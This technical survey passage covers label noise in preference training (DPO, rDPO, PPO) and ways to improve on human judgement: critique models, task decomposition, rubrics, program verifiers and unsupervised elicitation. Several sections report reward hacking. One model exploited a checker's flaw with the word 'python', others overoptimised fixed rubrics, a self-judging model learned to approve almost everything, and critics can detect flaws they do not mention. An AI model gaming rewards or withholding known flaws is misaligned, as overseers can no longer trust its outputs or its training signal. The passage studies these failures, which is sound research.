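$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_+ - \varepsilon \ell_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell_- - \varepsilon \ell_+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell_+ = \ell_+.$$

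The errors cancel on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero, as it should, because coin tosses contain no information.

This correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real errors depend on the example, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If the errors consistently favour one kind of answer, the correction can make them worse. For example, the labeller who overrates confidence is wrong in about 31% of pairs overall but prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one 62% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.31$, the corrected loss trains the model as though careful labellers would prefer the confident wrong answer 82% of the time.

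Ye and colleagues tried three such methods on GSM8K with the small judge. Besides rDPO, they tested cDPO, which assumes that each label has a fixed chance of being wrong but doesn't try to cancel the errors, and IPO, which limits how closely the model fits the comparisons.

| Method | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
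| rDPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.9% |

None of them improved after the first round, and rDPO did slightly worse than plain DPO throughout. The team attributes this to systematic errors by the small judge.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests two kinds of error separately by reversing labels either at random or according to the answers' length. It compares DPO, Dr.DPO (which gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly), and its own method, GAPO. The figures are the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly; guessing would give 50%.

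| Method | No flips | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | By length, 10% | By length, 20% | By length, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping labels did limited harm until the flips were very common. Reversing 10% of labels based on length harmed plain DPO more than reversing 40% at random. Dr.DPO worked with a small amount of length bias but fell below chance with more. This is probably because, once the bias is common enough for the model to learn, correct labels that contradict it fit badly and the method gives them less weight. The experiment used one 2.8-billion-parameter model and artificial flips, but the pattern is what Ye and colleagues' explanation would predict.

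Even random errors can hurt performance. In *CompassDPO* (2026), rDPO and cDPO slowed the decline on safety data with up to 30% random flips, but performance still dropped noticeably. Dr.DPO did best among the existing methods. Robust methods can also do worse than plain DPO when the labels are clean, as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found, though plain DPO lost to the paper's own method as noise increased.

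Developers can reduce the effect of labellers' shared bias if they know what the bias is. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for a named bias, such as a preference for length or formatting, to account for the part of labellers' choices that it explains. DPO without this term learned the shared bias in every setting tested, and adding the term removed most of it. But developers can only add terms for biases they suspect, and nobody can anticipate all the ways labellers will misjudge work they don't understand.

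### Other forms of reinforcement learning

Ye and colleagues tested DPO but not RLHF with a separate reward model, a limitation they acknowledge. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) provides part of the missing evidence. It trained one reward model on clean comparisons and another on comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then used each to train a language model with PPO. The language model trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the one trained with the noisy reward model. With the noisy reward model, quality as measured by a third model declined late in training, and the language model moved further from its starting point.

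Random flips preserve the order of the scores only if there are enough comparisons to average them out. With too few, a reward model can memorise individual wrong labels, and PPO can then exploit the resulting errors. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore doesn't remove the problem. However, this experiment differs from Ye and colleagues' test because it started from ordinary demonstrations and flipped labels at random.

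There is more evidence on reinforcement learning where a program or model checks each answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the model learned to exploit this error. However, one Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were randomly reversed, so random errors aren't always mild.

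*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes some of the reassuring results. It reports that an earlier "noisy" dataset contained many correct labels, and that methods meant to stabilise training didn't help when the labels were actually wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics by estimating how often the checker wrongly accepts or rejects answers and adjusting the reward. Like rDPO, it assumes that these errors don't depend on what the model writes.

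### A weak judge that did better than people

The clearest evidence against a general failure of DPO comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model on 30% of a set of human comparisons, had it label the remaining pairs, and used DPO to train a larger model on those labels. This follows Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. Their addition is to weight each pair by the small model's confidence,

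$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. A pair 2 points apart gets a weight of 0.76, and one 0.1 points apart gets 0.05.

On a set of Anthropic's comparisons, the small models agreed with the human labels only about 63% of the time. Yet DPO with the weighted labels did better than DPO with human labels on the same pairs, as measured by how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the SFT model's. Averaged over three datasets, the rates were 60.3% with the weighted labels and 58.4% with human labels for one 13-billion-parameter model, and 75.6% and 73.7% for a 14-billion one. By this measure, DPO on a weak judge's labels also improved on SFT.

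The difference from Ye and colleagues' result is more likely to come from the judges' training than from confidence alone, because Ye and colleagues also kept only their judge's most confident choices for DPO. (Without that filter, one round of DPO on GSM8K reached 32% instead of 36%.) Afzali and colleagues' small model learned from the same kind of pairs that it later labelled. Ye and colleagues' judge learned to tell correct answers from a small model's rough attempts, but then had to choose between two answers from a larger model, which may go wrong in less obvious ways.

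The two studies also measure different things. Afzali and colleagues' human labels were noisy, and a small model trained on thousands of them may smooth out individual labellers' mistakes. If most labellers share a bias, however, the small model will learn it and probably label the affected pairs with high confidence, so the weighting will give those pairs more influence. A reward model trained on human preferences may share the bias too, in which case the bias would raise the evaluation score. GSM8K has right answers, so a judge's mistakes there lower accuracy. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

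## Getting a better target than one person's unaided judgement

Weighting or correcting a labeller's choices can't reveal a flaw that the labeller never noticed. To catch such flaws, a developer has to change how people judge or take some of the judging away from them. Which change helps depends on why the labeller missed the flaw.

| Why the labeller fails | What the developer can do | What the new target relies on |
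|---|---|---|
| Misses a flaw | Show the labeller a model's criticisms of the answer | The labeller can tell a real flaw from an invented one |
| Has no time to read the material | Split the task into parts that a person can check | Good parts add up to a good whole |
| Rewards the wrong qualities, such as a confident tone | Score stated criteria one at a time | The criteria cover what matters |
| Can't judge whether the answer is correct | Run tests, match a known answer or check a formal proof | Passing the check means that the answer is good |
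| Knows less than the model | Train on labels that the model finds coherent | The model already has the right concept |

### Showing the labeller what to look for

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write short critiques of answers. They hoped people would find it easier to confirm a flaw than to discover one.

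In the main experiment, labellers looked for faults in summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted, so the team knew what labellers ought to find. Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help, and took about as long. With critiques, labellers also found fault with 78% of ordinary model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

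A rough calculation shows what this could do for comparisons. Suppose a labeller compares a flawed summary with a sound one and prefers whichever has no fault that they know of. If they see a fault in both or in neither, they toss a coin. Let $s$ be the chance that they notice the real flaw and $f$ the chance that they wrongly find one in the sound summary. If the two are independent, they choose correctly with probability

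$$s(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[sf + (1-s)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 + s - f}{2}.$$

With no false alarms, increasing $s$ from 27% to 45% raises accuracy from 63.5% to 72.5%. But if the critiques also made labellers believe in a false flaw 18% of the time, accuracy would fall back to 63.5%.

Assisted labellers made more invalid criticisms in the experiment, but the number of valid ones rose by more. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unassisted labellers'. Because assisted labellers made more criticisms overall, invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96.

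*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention, and the team used these rankings for RLHF. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

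CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Wherever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

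This is good evidence that one labeller's approval lets real faults into training data. It is less clear how much the critiques improved anyone's judgement. The 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general, so part of the difference comes from which answers were checked. Some reviewers may also have believed in faults that weren't there, and nobody had an independent list of errors to check their judgements against.

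CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than it did alone and caught about as many bugs. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. They also didn't train a model on the improved labels. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, which would lead many labellers to make the same mistake instead of different ones.

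A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues had their models choose between two answers, either by directly predicting which was flawed or by writing critiques for a person to assess. Direct prediction worked better, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. The models could evidently detect some flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques.

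### Splitting the task into parts

A labeller would normally have to read a novel to judge a summary of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided this by dividing the work. A program cut each book into passages, and a model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating the process until one summary remained. Labellers wrote or compared summaries at each level, judging them only against the text the model had been given at that step. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the team estimated that labels for whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

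To test the result, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of individual parts, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. Some mistakes can't be spotted by reading only the part where they occur. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who had only that passage might well have accepted this. Small clues in a mystery are also easy to leave out, because each looks too minor to include until the ending shows why it mattered.

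Wu and colleagues also ran the equal-effort test that the earlier Reddit experiment lacked. The same trained labellers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons for a 6-billion-parameter model that summarised single passages. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. Training on 10,000 of each clearly beat SFT on 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison took a third as long as a demonstration, so the larger mixture took about as much labour as 13,300 demonstrations.

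People trained and paid for the task wrote these demonstrations, so careless Reddit posters can't explain the result. For this task, labellers' time was better spent on comparisons once the model had learned from several thousand good demonstrations. The test covers only one model size and fairly short passages, but it is much fairer than those in most early work.

### Stating the criteria

A labeller who gives one overall verdict can let a confident tone outweigh a factual error without realising it. A rubric lists what a good answer should do, and a person or model judges each item separately. The developer decides how much each item counts.

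*Soft-SVeRL* describes a simple version in which a language model turns each prompt into a checklist. If a user wants a recipe that is vegetarian, serves four and takes under half an hour, an answer that meets two of these gets a reward of $2/3$. Averaging the items also reduces random error. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to $1/4$, while the average of $K$ items with independent errors has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. In tests where a program could check whether the model had followed its instructions, training on such checklists raised the score by up to 11.1 points.

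However, partial credit can give a high score to an answer with a serious error. A medical answer that meets nine of ten requirements but gives the wrong dose would earn 0.9. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the items share, as when a judge approves every item because the answer is well written.

Models can also overoptimise a fixed rubric, even when people chose its criteria deliberately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* gives an example from fiction writing, where the rubric score rose steadily during training but the stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's. When the team trained models on one criterion at a time, even a sensible one such as plot coherence, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, although scores on that criterion kept rising.

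The proposed remedy is to change the criteria before the model has exploited them for long. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. A new criterion is added every 100 steps and gets half the weight, while the older ones split the rest equally. With four criteria, the newest has a weight of $1/2$ and the others $1/6$ each.

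Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs of stories. If each had independently picked the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only about 38%.

The team also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original on a fiction benchmark judged by an AI, and how much its score improved on the health benchmark HealthBench.

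| How the judge scored answers | When the criteria applied | Fiction: win rate | HealthBench: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | All from the start | 57.5% | 8.26% |
| In pairs | All from the start | 69.6% | Not reported |
| One at a time | Added gradually | 55.7% | 13.40% |
| In pairs | Added gradually | 73.9% | 14.60% |

Most of the benefit for fiction came from comparing stories in pairs, while for health questions adding the criteria gradually mattered more and comparisons added little. The researchers suggest this is because a judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but finds it easier to say which of two plots is clearer than to score one plot alone. So comparisons are still useful alongside a rubric when the criteria are matters of taste.

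Someone still has to write the criteria, and the judge has to be able to apply them. Checking whether a dose is correct requires the same medical knowledge as before. The judge must also stay outside the training. When *Soft-SVeRL* let a model judge its own answers while its answering and judging were both changing, the model learned to approve almost everything. Its measured reward rose, but its accuracy at following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers needed correctly labelled examples and a penalty for excessive approval to prevent this.

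### Using a program to check answers

Sometimes a program can judge the answer instead of a person, by comparing the final number with a known solution, running tests on code or checking a formal proof. The model can then learn from answers that no labeller could have written or assessed, provided it sometimes produces a correct one. But it will learn only to satisfy the check, as happened when code had to pass just two easy tests to be rewarded.

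Mathematical proofs show how much better a target can be than one person's unaided judgement. Suppose a model writes 1,000 mathematical manuscripts, and half of them come with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The other half could contain errors that nobody has noticed.

For the formal proofs, a developer could use Lean's verdict as a reward even if no available labeller could follow the argument. A person would still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, since Lean can't check that. The other 500 manuscripts would need expert readers. If each took three working days, one specialist would need about six years to read them.

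For most tasks, a developer has no perfect way to check answers but may have many poor ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. Some were far better than others, so a simple average gave the poor ones too much influence. Weighting each by its accuracy on questions with known answers improved results by up to 11.2 points, but that required a lot of correct labels.

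Their method, Weaver, estimates most of this from how often the judges agree. In a simplified version, suppose judge $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the answer is good or bad, and the judges' errors are independent. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of answers on which judges $i$ and $j$ give the same verdict, then

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find their three accuracies. For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 66% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%, then

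$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8,$$

so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 70% and 60% of the time. Nobody has had to supply a correct answer. (The calculation assumes that the judges do better than chance. Weaver also uses correct labels for about 1% of the data, to estimate how often the model is right.)

Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks, picking from several answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. The experiment used the judges' scores only to select answers, not to train the model. Training on those scores would push the model harder towards answers that exploit any weakness the judges share.

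Shared errors can also distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose judges 2 and 3 both overrate confident answers, so they agree 70% of the time instead of 54%, though their accuracies are unchanged. The same equations now give an accuracy of 68% for judge 1 and 95% for judge 2. This underestimates the best judge and overestimates one with a shared bias, much as labellers with a common bias look reliable when judged only by how often they agree.

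### Using the model's own labels

Developers can also look for labels in what the model learned during pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ as

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

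The sum is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the rest, which is likely if all the labels follow one concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. The other term rules out contradictory sets of labels, such as one in which A is better than B and B is better than A. Without it, the search could give every example the same label, which is very easy to predict.

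The algorithm typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label most likely under the model, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes this as preferring the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model, which discourages arbitrary patterns.

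The team fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting false claims | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better reply | 65.5% (one person's choices) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
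| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct answers) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The blog task comes closest to having a labeller who knows less than the model. Five people were right only 60% of the time, so neither their demonstrations nor their judgements would have been much use. The pretrained model had evidently learned the relevant patterns, and the search recovered them without human help.

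In one control experiment, random errors did more harm than systematic ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The team randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels. The model did better when the examples in its prompt had its own labels than when they had the randomly corrupted ones. The team suspects that the model's mistakes at least fit its understanding of the task, while random mistakes obscure what the task is.

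The method can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance. It would probably have the same difficulty with a company's house style or policy on a disputed question, which the designers have to specify. The search may also settle on the wrong concept. If the model can predict which claims sound popular more easily than which are true, labels for popularity could fit together better than labels for truth.

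Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests make unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. Those tests often contain no feature more prominent than truth, have equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can definitely answer. They built datasets without each of these advantages, and none of the methods they tried worked reliably on any of them. This included methods that train on easy questions with known answers before moving to harder ones. Combining these with unsupervised methods helped only partly.

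In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, an assistant trained without human labels matched one trained with them, but both were scored by a reward model from Claude 4 Opus. If that reward model had learned from human preferences, as seems likely, the test shows that a model's own labels can reproduce conventional judgements, but not whether they are better in cases where people judge badly.

### When someone can supply the right answer

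A developer who can get correct demonstrations cheaply needs none of these remedies. Sagtani and Garg studied such a case in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They wrote a program that generates broken setups for training AI models, along with the correct diagnosis of each. A second program grades answers with partial credit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,200 of these diagnosis tasks.

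| Training | Score on hard tasks | Score on unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT on 1,200 demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

SFT accounted for nearly all the improvement. Reinforcement learning after SFT had no detectable effect on the hard tasks the team had chosen as its main test. On unfamiliar variants of those tasks, it added a third of a point out of 100, which was just distinguishable from zero.

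Sagtani and Garg hypothesise that the errors left after SFT varied too little for the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to learn much from them. GRPO has the model write eight answers to each task and compares each score with the group's average. If all eight answers earn 0.75, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. After SFT, the model often made the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it hadn't fully solved, all three of its test answers earned identical scores. The hypothesis could be tested on tasks where the remaining errors vary.

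The result supports collecting demonstrations first when they are reliable, and judging any later reinforcement learning by how much it improves on the SFT model. A developer who compared the final model only with the starting one would credit reinforcement learning with about 52 points, nearly all of which came from SFT.

But the experiment is weak evidence about demonstrations written by people. The generating program computed every answer, so the demonstrations had no slips, shared misconceptions or differences of style. Nobody could produce 1,200 perfect answers this way for a request such as a tactful letter. Each task had a definite solution in a fixed format, and even the unfamiliar variants came from the same family of programs. The reward also came from a program, so the experiment doesn't test human comparisons either. Reinforcement learning ran for only 60 steps, with one random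 seed, and a longer run or a larger model might have gained more.

### What developers now pay people for

Early assistants relied heavily on carefully written human answers for SFT. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now pay people mainly to compare answers, to write prompts that determine which subjects the model practises, and to work on problems at the limit of what models can do. Models write many of the ordinary SFT answers, as they did for Tülu 3, and developers can filter these with the same kinds of checks they use as rewards.

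Developers can also produce some comparisons without people. In Lambert's example, the request is for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with "g". A model writes one poem from the full request and another from the request without the "g" rule. The developer then attaches the full request to both poems and marks the one that follows the rule as the winner. In mathematics, the developer can mark a correct solution as the winner over an incorrect one.

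Human comparisons remain useful for qualities that nobody can check this way, but they are expensive and awkward to collect. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer often has to discard more of the early batches, while labellers are still learning what it wants. Comparisons also work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so they can become less useful if the training team isn't ready for them. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because SFT doesn't depend on what the model would have written.

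Because of this trouble and expense, many new teams use judgements from AI models or reward models that someone else has trained. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Anthropic still had high-quality human comparisons to use as the baseline in its Claude 4 Sonnet experiment. The researchers suspect that the assistant trained on them did better at mathematics and coding because the human labels were more reliable on those tasks, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.
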